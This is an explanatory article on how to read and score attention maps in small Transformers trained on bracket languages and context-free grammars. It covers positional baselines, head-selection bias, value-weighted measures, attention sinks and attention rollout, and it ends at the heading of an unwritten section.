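# What attention maps show about grammatical structure in small Transformers trained on formal languages

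## Attention, formal languages and the claims at stake

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and most language models now use some version of it. Its central component is the attention head, which lets each position in the sequence take in information from other positions. For every input, a head computes a table of weights called the attention matrix. Each row shows how much one position draws from each position available to it. The matrix is also called an attention map because researchers often draw it as a heat map.

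Vaswani and colleagues inspected some of their own attention maps and remarked that many heads appeared to behave in ways related to the syntax and meaning of the sentences. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that attention visualisation became a popular research method around 2019, and that a dispute followed over whether attention is enough to explain a model's internals.

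Part of that dispute can be studied in the simpler setting of formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as the set of all correctly nested bracket sequences. When a small Transformer learns such a language, its attention matrices can appear to trace the tree that the grammar assigns to each string. The question is whether this pattern shows that the model encodes the tree, that it uses the tree, or neither.

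### One attention head, step by step

Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a vector and usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position. A string of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. An attention head has three learned matrices and multiplies every vector by each of them:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The results are the query, key and value vectors of position $i$. Queries and keys only set the attention weights. The value vector is the content a position supplies.

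To find how much position $i$ draws from position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of the query and key vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the softmax gradients too small to learn from.

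A model that learns to predict the next token must not see that token in advance. A causal mask therefore sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The softmax function then turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the value vectors:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j > i, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j.$$

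The last matrix, $W_O$, converts the average back to the size of the original vectors. The numbers $A_{ij}$ form the attention matrix. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), each row is a probability vector over the tokens that a position reads from, and the mask makes the matrix lower triangular. Not all published figures follow this layout. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) transposes the matrix, so its columns sum to 1.

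Suppose the third position of a string has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third positions. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is then $W_O(0.67\,v_1 + 0.24\,v_2 + 0.09\,v_3)$. On a heat map, the first cell would be the darkest. But if $v_1$ is close to zero, the first position contributes almost nothing to the output, and the heat map would not show this.

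*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that where a head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the source, which is all an attention map shows, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine the content.

A layer usually has several heads that work in parallel, and the model adds their outputs together. A residual connection also adds the vector already at that position, so information can pass through a layer without going through any head. A feed-forward network, made of two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them, then transforms the vector at each position separately. LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes variants that apply LayerNorm before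 the attention and feed-forward steps from variants that apply it after. A final linear map and a softmax give a probability for every possible next token.

Of these parts, only attention carries information from one position to another, so it is a good place to look for traces of grammar. Attention weights are harder to interpret after the first layer, because the vector at each bracket is by then a mixture of that bracket and whatever earlier tokens the first layer's heads have added. A large second-layer weight on an open bracket is a weight on that mixture, and the bracket itself may be a small part of it.

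### Grammars, trees and brackets

A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules. It has terminal symbols, which appear in the finished strings, and nonterminal symbols, which stand for phrases and don't appear in the finished strings. Generation starts from a nonterminal called the root and replaces each nonterminal with the right-hand side of one of its rules until only terminals remain. The replacements form a tree.

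Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a family of such grammars over the terminals 1, 2 and 3. In one of them, the nonterminal 11 can become 8 8, and 8 can become either 3 1 1 or 1 2. These rules can produce the stretch 3 1 1 1 2, whose tree has 11 at the top and two 8s below it. The first 8 ends at the third position, and the second 8 and the 11 both end at the fifth. Allen-Zhu and Li call these end points, which are constituent boundaries, "NT-ends".

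The same grammar has a nonterminal 9 that can become 1 1. A reader who sees 1 1 therefore cannot tell from nearby symbols alone whether it forms a 9 or belongs to the end of an 8. Resolving such ambiguity generally takes dynamic programming, which finds all the ways to parse short stretches and combines them into parses of longer ones.

Brackets are a much simpler case. A Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, contains the correctly nested strings over $k$ types of brackets. A grammar with one nonterminal, $S$, can generate it by replacing each $S$ with either the empty string or an open bracket, an $S$, the matching closed bracket and another $S$. With round and square brackets, `[()]` belongs to the language and `([)]` does not.

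The standard way to check a string uses a stack, a list in which items can be added or removed only at the top. Reading from left to right, the procedure pushes each opening bracket onto the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top item and checks that the two brackets match. It accepts the string if every pair matches and the stack is empty at the end.

| Step | Reading `[()]` | Stack afterwards | Reading `([)]` | Stack afterwards | Depth, either string |
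|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | `[` | `(` | `(` | 1 |
| 2 | `(` | `[ (` | `[` | `( [` | 2 |
| 3 | `)` | `[` | `)` | mismatch with `[`, reject | 1 |
| 4 | `]` | empty, accept | `]` | | 0 |

Depth is the number of open brackets so far minus the number of closed ones. For a valid string it equals the height of the stack:

$$\text{depth}(w_{1:i}) = \#\text{open}(w_{1:i}) - \#\text{closed}(w_{1:i}).$$

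The two strings in the table have the same depth at every step, so counting depth cannot distinguish them. Counting each type of bracket separately doesn't help either. Strobl and colleagues describe a relative of the Dyck language, Shuffle-Dyck, which requires only that each type be balanced once the other types are erased, and `([)]` meets that requirement. Rejecting `([)]` requires tracking which bracket is on top of the stack.

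To predict the next token, a model needs little more than the top item on the stack of unclosed brackets. An opening bracket of any type may follow any valid prefix. A closing bracket may follow only if the stack is not empty, and it must match the top item. One natural prediction from theory is therefore a stack-like pattern, in which a head puts most of its weight on the last unclosed bracket. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) was the first paper to report attention maps that resembled this pattern.

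Many experiments use a bounded version of the language, whose depth never exceeds a limit $D$. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue that the limit makes the language more like human language, where clauses are rarely nested more than three deep. The limit also makes the task easier in principle, because a machine with finitely many states can keep track of every possible stack. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4, there are only 31. Success on bounded brackets therefore does not prove that a model has learned unlimited recursion.

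### Why researchers use formal languages

Formal languages are useful here mainly because the process that generates each string also provides its correct tree. For English, linguists have to supply the trees, and they do not always agree. Allen-Zhu and Li add that arguing that a model's internals match an algorithm requires a well-defined algorithm that solves the task, and nobody has one for most of the impressive skills of language models. For context-free grammars, such algorithms can be found in textbooks.

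The usual defence of studying brackets, which might seem too artificial to matter, is the Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem: every context-free language can be produced by taking a Dyck language, keeping only the strings that also belong to some regular language (one that a finite-state machine can recognise), and then replacing or deleting symbols. Yao and colleagues conclude that Dyck languages contain the essence of hierarchical structure. English has the same nesting in a sentence such as "the keys that the man holds are old", where the pair "man … holds" sits inside the pair "keys … are".

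Experimenters can also set the number of bracket types, the nesting depth and the string length, and hold back whole ranges of each for testing. For each language, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 126. Allen-Zhu and Li could rule out simple memorisation because their hardest grammar probably generates more than $10^{80}$ strings, while a random string of the same length has almost no chance of being grammatical.

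The models can also be small. The bracket models of Ebrahimi and colleagues had two layers, four heads per layer and about 1.6 million parameters. At that size, a researcher can train the same architecture many times from different random starting points and check whether a pattern recurs, but a result about two layers and four kinds of symbol may not carry over to anything larger.

### Four different claims

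Discussions of attention maps tend to slide between statements that need different evidence:

- Behaviour: the model acts as if it knew the grammar.
- Encoding: the model's internal vectors contain the tree.
- Correlation: the attention weights line up with the tree.
- Use: the model's computation depends on the tree, by way of those weights.

Testing a model's behaviour requires new strings, preferably longer or deeper than the training strings, and chosen so that simpler strategies fail. A test set without strings like `([)]` would not distinguish a model that tracks the stack from one that counts each bracket type. A generative model also has to produce varied output, so Allen-Zhu and Li measured whether their models' completions were grammatical, how diverse they were, and how closely the models' probabilities followed the grammar's. Even a perfect score would not show which algorithm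 the model uses.

The usual evidence for encoding comes from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a grammatical property from the model's internal vectors. The probe's simplicity matters because a powerful enough probe could do the parsing itself. In an unambiguous language the string determines the tree, so any vector that preserved the whole string would contain the tree in a trivial sense. Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes and recovered the nonterminals almost perfectly from their GPT-style models.

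A probe cannot establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) attributes this limit to the set-up, in which the probe is trained separately, after the model has finished training, so its success is evidence only about the vectors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) calls probes correlational if they look for whether a property is present and causal if they look for how a model uses it.

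Showing that attention correlates with grammatical structure requires a score computed over many strings and a baseline, because a few heat maps cannot rule out a simpler explanation. Brackets often close soon after they open, so a head that always attends most to nearby positions will attend to the matching bracket fairly often without any sensitivity to grammar.

Use is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the model's internals and checks its output. The most common intervention is ablation, which means removing a head and measuring how much performance drops. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but that only causal tests like these can establish which patterns drive behaviour.

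Attention heads with equally concentrated attention can differ greatly in their effect on a model's output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a Transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer focused on few positions to the same degree. Removing one had about five times the effect of removing any other head in any layer, while removing the other changed almost nothing. The study did not test whether attention followed a tree, but a tree-shaped map can likewise fail to show how much a head affects the output.

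A drop in accuracy after ablating a head shows that the head supplied something the model used, which need not be the tree. A sharper test would shift the head's attention weight from the correct open bracket to one of another type and check whether the predicted closing bracket changes to match. A model may also compute with the tree even when no single attention map displays it, so a negative result about maps does not rule the tree out. Wen and colleagues argue that even Transformers that generalise well on brackets need not have attention patterns that reflect the structure of the task.

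Allen-Zhu and Li's study contains several of these kinds of evidence and mostly keeps them apart, with separate results for generation, hidden states and attention. They then suggest that their models implement something like dynamic programming, because attention between constituent boundaries resembles the way such an algorithm passes information. Their suggestion is a claim about use, but the resemblance they cite for it is evidence of correlation.

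## How attention matrices are read and scored

Methods for scoring attention against a grammar's tree range from looking at one heat map to comparing whole models. A score means little without a baseline, the score a head could reach if its attention didn't depend on the tree.

The string `(()[])` is long enough to show how each method works. Its closing brackets are at positions 3, 5 and 6, with $m(3)=2$, $m(5)=4$ and $m(6)=1$, where $m(i)$ is the position of the bracket that matches the one at position $i$.

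### From one heat map to a score

In a heat map for a single string $w$, the shade of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ represents

$$A_{ij}(w).$$

Heat maps are useful for noticing a pattern, but whoever makes the figure chooses the string, the layer and the head. The colour scale also affects which patterns are visible. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) point out that a few tokens receive most of the weight in any one head, which makes the rest of the pattern hard to see. They therefore take the logarithm of the weights. This preserves the order of the weights but shrinks the differences between them, so a moderately dark cell may stand for a very small weight.

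Averaging over $N$ strings of the same length removes the choice of string:

$$\bar A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} A_{ij}(w^{(s)}).$$

But averaging can also hide the structure. In `()()` the last bracket matches position 3, and in `(())` it matches position 1. A head that always put all its weight on the matching bracket would have an average weight of 0.5 on each of those positions. So would a head that split its weight equally between them in both strings, regardless of which one held the match. A second map showing the standard deviations would distinguish the two heads, because only the first head's weights change from string to string.

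It is usually better to average over a relation than over fixed positions. The simplest such score is the share of closing brackets whose largest weight falls on the matching bracket:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{j \le i} A_{ij} = m(i)\right].$$

Here $C$ is the set of all closing brackets in the test strings, and the term in square brackets is 1 when true and 0 when false.

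This score ignores how large the largest weight is. Suppose that row 6 of the example has a weight of 0.25 on the matching bracket and 0.15 on each of the other five positions. The head gets full marks for that row even though three quarters of its weight is elsewhere. The total weight on related positions captures the difference:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\ \sum_{j \in R(i)} A_{ij}.$$

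$R(i)$ is the set of positions that the grammar relates to position $i$. For matching brackets it has one member, but in a richer grammar it might include every constituent boundary inside a phrase. The row just described scores 0.25. A row with 0.45 on the matching bracket and 0.50 on one other position would score 0.45 by mass and 0 by largest weight, so both scores are worth reporting.

Both scores also depend on which row the researcher reads. A next-token model predicts the bracket at position 6 from its output at position 5. A test of whether attention helps the model choose that bracket should therefore use row 5, where the last unclosed bracket is at position 1. Row 6 shows what the head does after the model has read the closing bracket.

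The last method compares two matrices with each other, without reference to a grammar. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured the distance between attention heads with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions through their average. For rows $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$,

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}.$$

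The divergence is 0 for identical rows and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for rows with no position in common. Clark and colleagues added it up over all the tokens in their data. Dividing by the number of rows gives an average distance that does not grow with the amount of text:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{JS}(A_i, B_i).$$

In the example, a head that always attends to the matching bracket and one that always attends to the previous token agree on rows 3 and 5 and disagree completely on row 6. Their average distance over those three rows is 0.23.

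The same distance formula works for heads from two separately trained models, provided that both models receive the same strings. Head numbers don't correspond across training runs, so the researcher first has to pair each head in one model with its closest counterpart in the other. A large distance shows that the attention weights differ, but the two heads may still produce the same output. Wen and colleagues studied how much attention varies between training runs.

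### What a head can score without any grammar

A head that always attends to the previous token, regardless of which brackets appear, scores 2 out of 3 on `(()[])`. It is right at positions 3 and 5, where the matching opening bracket comes immediately before, and wrong at position 6.

The example is not unusually kind to this head. Among balanced strings with $n$ pairs of brackets, exactly as many strings have $k$ pairs that close immediately as have $n+1-k$. The average is therefore $(n+1)/2$ such pairs per string. If all the strings are equally likely, the previous-token head has an expected score of

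$$\frac{(n+1)/2}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2n}.$$

The head's score is 2/3 with three pairs and 0.51 with fifty, and it stays above one half however long the strings get. A training set with mostly shallow nesting would raise the score.

Reading the rows from which the model makes its predictions does not solve the problem, because a head that only ever attends to its own position then scores 2 out of 3. The model predicts the closing brackets at positions 3, 5 and 6 from positions 2, 4 and 5. The last unclosed brackets at those points are at positions 2, 4 and 1, so the head is correct in the first two cases.

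The natural baseline is therefore the best head that uses position alone. For each relation, the researcher finds the distance $\delta$ that is right most often:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{pos}} = \max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[m(i) = i - \delta\right].$$

A trained head is interesting to the extent that it beats this figure. It also helps to report the score separately for closing brackets that directly follow another closing bracket (only position 6 in the example), since the previous-token head always gets those wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li instead subtracted the part of each attention weight that depends only on distance.

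Some strategies depend on the brackets but ignore nesting. For example, a head might attend to the most recent opening bracket, even if that bracket has already been closed. This head also scores 2 out of 3, because at position 6 it attends to the square bracket at position 4. Restricting it to brackets of the same type does not help, because it then attends to position 2. On some strings these strategies can do better than any fixed distance, so a position-only baseline would not expose them, and a careful study would score them as baselines too.

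An untrained model provides a different check. It has the same architecture and the same number of heads, but random weights. In a causal model, early positions have few places to look, and this alone produces some correct answers. A head that spreads its weight evenly over every position it can see, including its own, has an average mass on the matching brackets of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.23.$$

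On longer strings the figure would be much lower, so scores from strings of different lengths are hard to compare without it.

Shuffling can separate position from content. If the researcher rearranges the six brackets at random but keeps the original links (3 to 2, 5 to 4 and 6 to 1), the previous-token head still scores 2 out of 3, while a head that was tracking the brackets should do worse. However, a shuffled string is usually ungrammatical, and a trained model may behave oddly on it for reasons unrelated to the tree. The researcher can instead keep the strings intact and exchange their trees, so that each attention matrix is scored against the tree of another string of the same length. Over the whole set of strings, a position-only head has exactly the same average score with the exchanged trees as with the right ones.

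### What the baselines did to results for English

The best-known early studies to use such baselines examined BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. BERT has no causal mask, so its heads can attend to both earlier and later words. These studies used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, such as a direct object to its verb.

Clark and colleagues took the word with the largest weight as a head's prediction and compared it with the annotated tree. They tested all 144 heads of the smaller version of BERT on newspaper text. For direct objects, the best head was right 86.8% of the time, while always picking the word at the best fixed distance was right 40.0% of the time. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4%, barely above the 70.2% from always choosing the next word. The highest score was 99.1%, for particles such as the "up" in "give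 up", but the baseline there was 91.4%. Without the baselines, the result for particles would look stronger than the result for direct objects.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the larger BERT and added an untrained copy of it. These are some of their accuracies, in per cent:

| Relation | Best head, trained BERT | Most common distance | Best head, untrained BERT |
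|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Clause as subject | 48.1 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

The positional baseline scores higher than the untrained model in every row. Researchers who compared BERT only with an untrained model would have concluded that one of its heads specializes in adjectives, when most of that head's score could come from the distance between words.

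Neither study found a head that recovered whole trees. The best single head of Clark and colleagues linked 34.5% of all words correctly, and the rule of always choosing the next word managed 26.3%. Htut and colleagues also extracted a complete tree from each matrix by choosing the set of links $T$ with the greatest total weight:

$$T^* = \arg\max_{T}\sum_{(i,j) \in T} A_{ij},$$

where $T$ ranges over all the trees that connect every word. The resulting trees were not much better than a chain that links each word to its neighbour, even though the method started from the correct root and the chain did not.

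Looking at one head at a time may miss structure that several heads share. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all 144 BERT heads together. It scored 61% on whole trees, and 77% when it could also use GloVe vectors, which represent word meanings. The same classifier scored 30% with attention maps from a BERT whose word and position vectors were trained but whose other weights were random. A network that received only the word vectors and the distances between words scored 58%. This is the fairest baseline for the 77% result, and the 19-point gap is still substantial. But because the classifier was trained, the result shows only that the maps contain information about syntax, not that any head follows the tree.

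### Picking the best head after the fact

All of these studies use the scores to pick the best head for each relation, then report that head. With enough heads, some will match any relation by chance.

Imagine a head that chooses one visible position at random in each row. Its chance of getting all three closing brackets in `(()[])` right is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{90}$. For $H$ independent heads of this kind, the chance that at least one is perfect is

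$$1 - \left(\tfrac{89}{90}\right)^{H}.$$

The chance that at least one random head gets a perfect score is about 9% in a small bracket model with eight heads, and 80% in a model with 144. An imperfect score can also look interesting, and the chance that at least one of eight random heads gets two or more brackets right is 68%. A figure that shows the best head on one short string is therefore very weak evidence.

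Testing on more strings quickly reduces the chance that a head with random attention scores well, but it doesn't help with a head whose fixed attention pattern happens to match the relation. Among many heads, some will attend to the previous token, some to the first token, and some to whichever bracket type their random starting weights favoured. The best of these will keep its score on any number of strings from the same source.

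The number of comparisons can also exceed the number of heads. Clark and colleagues tested every head in both directions, from the dependent word to its governing word and the reverse, which makes more than 4,000 combinations for the 14 relations in their table. They included several of those relations because heads did well on them. They also chose the best-scoring baseline, but from a much smaller set of distances between words.

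Part of the solution is to choose the head on one set of strings and report its score on another:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h\ \text{acc}_h(\text{selection strings}), \qquad \text{report } \text{acc}_{h^*}(\text{test strings}).$$

The other part is to give the baseline the same advantage. Htut and colleagues did this with their untrained BERT, so each of its scores in the table also comes from the best of 384 heads. Its highest score there, 22.2%, is for clauses that act as subjects, which are rare. Choosing the best head on a small sample would produce a high score like this, although adverbial clauses are also rare and the untrained model scored only 13.3% on them.

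Selecting the best head cannot plausibly explain the direct-object result, because the best score of 86% is far above anything in the untrained model, and the two studies found nearly the same figure with different versions of BERT and different texts. The results are more doubtful for relations where the best head beats the best fixed distance by only a few points.

Researchers have recently tried to avoid hand-picking patterns. Katzy and colleagues trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of 72 million attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of language models for computer code, then grouped the maps by the patterns the image model had learned. One of their tasks was predicting the right closing bracket in Java programs. Since nobody specifies a relation in advance, the method can find patterns that researchers would not think to look for. It also makes the selection problem larger,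 because anyone who searches thousands of recurring patterns for one that resembles a tree will probably find one.

Katzy and colleagues trained only on attention maps from cases where StarCoder2 had predicted correctly, so a pattern's frequency in those maps does not show that it is linked to success. In a separate test, a classifier that used the patterns distinguished correct from incorrect predictions with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. Switching off selected heads improved the model's accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made it collapse. These results are some evidence that the patterns matter to the model's output, though they do not link the patterns to the structure of the code.

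### Including the value vectors

All the scores so far ignore the value vectors, although position $j$ contributes $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to a head's output and not just $A_{ij}$.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure the length of the whole product:

$$N_{ij} = \left\|A_{ij}\, W_O v_j\right\| = A_{ij}\left\|W_O v_j\right\|.$$

If the three vectors for the earlier row, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, have lengths of 0.1, 1 and 1, the weighted lengths are 0.067, 0.24 and 0.09. The first position then contributes the least, despite having the largest weight.

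In BERT, a token's attention weight and the length of its vector often offset each other. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the two for the separator token, a special symbol that marks the end of a passage, so heads that gave it more weight tended to give it a shorter vector. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, but vector lengths still typically varied by about a fifth in either direction. Weights alone were therefore a rough guide to how much ordinary words contributed, and were misleading for the separator.

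Any of the earlier scores can use $N_{ij}$ in place of $A_{ij}$. For the mass score, the researcher would first divide each row by its sum, since the weighted lengths do not add up to 1.

Length is still not the whole story, because vectors can cancel. If two positions have equal weights and their vectors point in opposite directions, the head's output is zero, although both have large weighted lengths. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account by measuring how far each term points the same way as the head's total output $h_i$:

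$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|W_O v_j\|}{\|h_i\|}\cdot\cos(h_i, W_O v_j).$$

These values add up to 1 across each row, and a negative value means that a position's contribution opposes the total. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared several measures on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by erasing the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. Erasing the tokens with the highest contribution weights did the most damage, and erasing those with the highest raw attention weights did the least. The main test excluded start tokens and similar tokens, so its results concern ordinary text.

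Measures of this kind cover only the attention layer. A position may contribute a great deal to a head's output but have no effect on the prediction if later layers don't use that contribution.

### Large weights on a start token

Clark and colleagues found that the separator token received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT. It appears twice in 128 positions, so it would receive about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Researchers now call a token that receives such a disproportionate share an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

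Sinks exist partly because softmax weights have to sum to 1. A head that looks for a particular pattern has nothing useful to add when the pattern is absent, but it must still put its weight somewhere. If it puts the weight on a token with a very short value vector, its output is close to zero and the residual connection carries the old vector forward almost unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) sets out the reason with the triangle inequality:

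$$\Big\|\sum_j A_{ij}v_j\Big\| \le \sum_j A_{ij}\|v_j\|.$$

If the start token has 90% of the weight and a value vector of length 0.1, and all the other value vectors have length 1, the output can be no longer than $0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19$. The start token contributes less than half of that maximum. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at the sink is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head, so these lengths are plausible.

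Some tasks force a softmax model to form an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a model that must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. To output zero, a head needs to put its weight on tokens whose value vectors are zero. Only the start token can have a zero vector, because the model needs the content of the ordinary tokens at the trigger. Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer model with a small enough error must almost always put nearly all its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger. In a deeper model, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the task without any sink.

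The experiments in the same paper used models as small as those in bracket studies. At positions other than the trigger, the one-layer softmax model put almost all its attention weight on the start token, averaged over 1,000 test sequences, with negligible standard deviation. So small models can form sinks too. Heads trained on bracket prediction may form them for a similar reason, because after a string such as `()` there is no unclosed bracket to attend to.

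A head with an attention sink can still be active. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained small models on two tasks that produced similar stripes in the attention map. In one, the head had to output nothing for certain tokens, and the sink's value vector shrank almost to zero. In the other, the model had to copy information from one token to all the others. That token also took most of the weight, but its value vector was as long as any other, and every position received roughly the same update. The attention map alone could not distinguish the two cases.

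The length of the value vector can. If a sink takes at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then Fesser and colleagues show that the sink's vector satisfies

$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, the limit is about 0.06. They found both kinds of sink in large image models. Interventions supported the distinction, since setting the value vector to zero made little difference for the idle kind but a clear difference for the other.

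Short value vectors may still matter in language models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually reduced the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of a LLaMA model, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that this vector tends to point away from those of other tokens, and they argue that it cancels the small contributions that add up from many weakly attended words. In the same model, the first token's attention weight explained only 8% of the variation in its contribution, compared with 45% for later tokens. A large weight on a start token is therefore a poor guide to whether the head is adding almost nothing or cancelling other tokens' contributions.

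For scoring, the usual solution is to leave the start token out and rescale the rest of the row:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i,\text{start}}}.$$

Suppose a closing bracket has an attention weight of 0.90 on the start token, 0.06 on its match and 0.04 on everything else. Rescaling the weights to exclude the start token raises the match's score from 0.06 to 0.60. The rescaled score measures only how the head divides its attention among the other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that when the start token's value vector is close to zero, the factor $1 - A_{i,\text{start}}$ scales the head's output. Here the factor is 0.10, so the output would be very small. Reporting the factor with the rescaled score keeps readers from mistaking such a head for an important one.

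A model without a start token may use the first bracket as its sink, and rescaling doesn't help in that case. In `(()[])`, the first bracket is also the match of the last one. A head that always put its weight on position 1 would therefore get position 6 right, the only closing bracket that the previous-token head gets wrong.

### Following attention through several layers

Above the first layer, each weight applies to a mixture of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace such weights back to the input tokens. Both average the heads in each layer and then mix the result with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection:

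$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I.$$

The first method, attention rollout, multiplies these matrices together from the bottom layer upwards:

$$R^{(1)} = \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad R^{(l)} = \hat A^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}.$$

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along every path from an input token to a position in a later layer, then adds up the results. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest total flow between the two, so a single path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows.

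Rollout and flow give different scores for two layers of previous-token heads. Each row of $\hat A$ has 0.5 on its own position and 0.5 on the one before. For position 6, rollout gives 0.25 to position 6, 0.5 to position 5 and 0.25 to position 4. Flow gives 0.5, 1 and 0.5, because it scores each input token separately and the values do not have to sum to 1. Both methods give zero to position 1, where the matching bracket is, because two layers reach back only to position 4.

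Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicted whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word symbol and measured the effect on the prediction. In the top layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, raw weights did better, at 0.69 against 0.32 for both rollout and flow. The advantage of rollout and flow also nearly disappeared in a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. For that model, the comparison was with gradients, another measure of each word's importance, and every correlation in the top layer was between 0.09 and 0.14.

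Both methods use only attention weights, ignoring the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

Rollout needs particular care in causal models, which include most models that generate text. Abnar and Zuidema developed it for a model without a causal mask. They warned that a mask would bias the results towards the first tokens, and they recommend correcting for the number of unmasked positions in each row. In a causal model with two layers and three positions, for example, rollout from the last position gives 0.32 to the first token and 0.24 to the second, even when attention is uniform.

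That correction does not account for sinks. If every later position puts 90% of its weight on the start token in both of two layers, rollout assigns the start token $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.45$, or about 70%, of the total. This figure would be the same even if the token's value vectors were close to zero in both layers.

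## Attention patterns that theory predicts for nested structure

Many of the patterns researchers look for in attention maps come from hand-built Transformers. A theorist chooses the weights of such a model so that it provably processes a nested language, and those weights determine its attention maps. Theorists developed the best-known constructions for brackets in response to a negative result.

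### The limit on unbounded nesting

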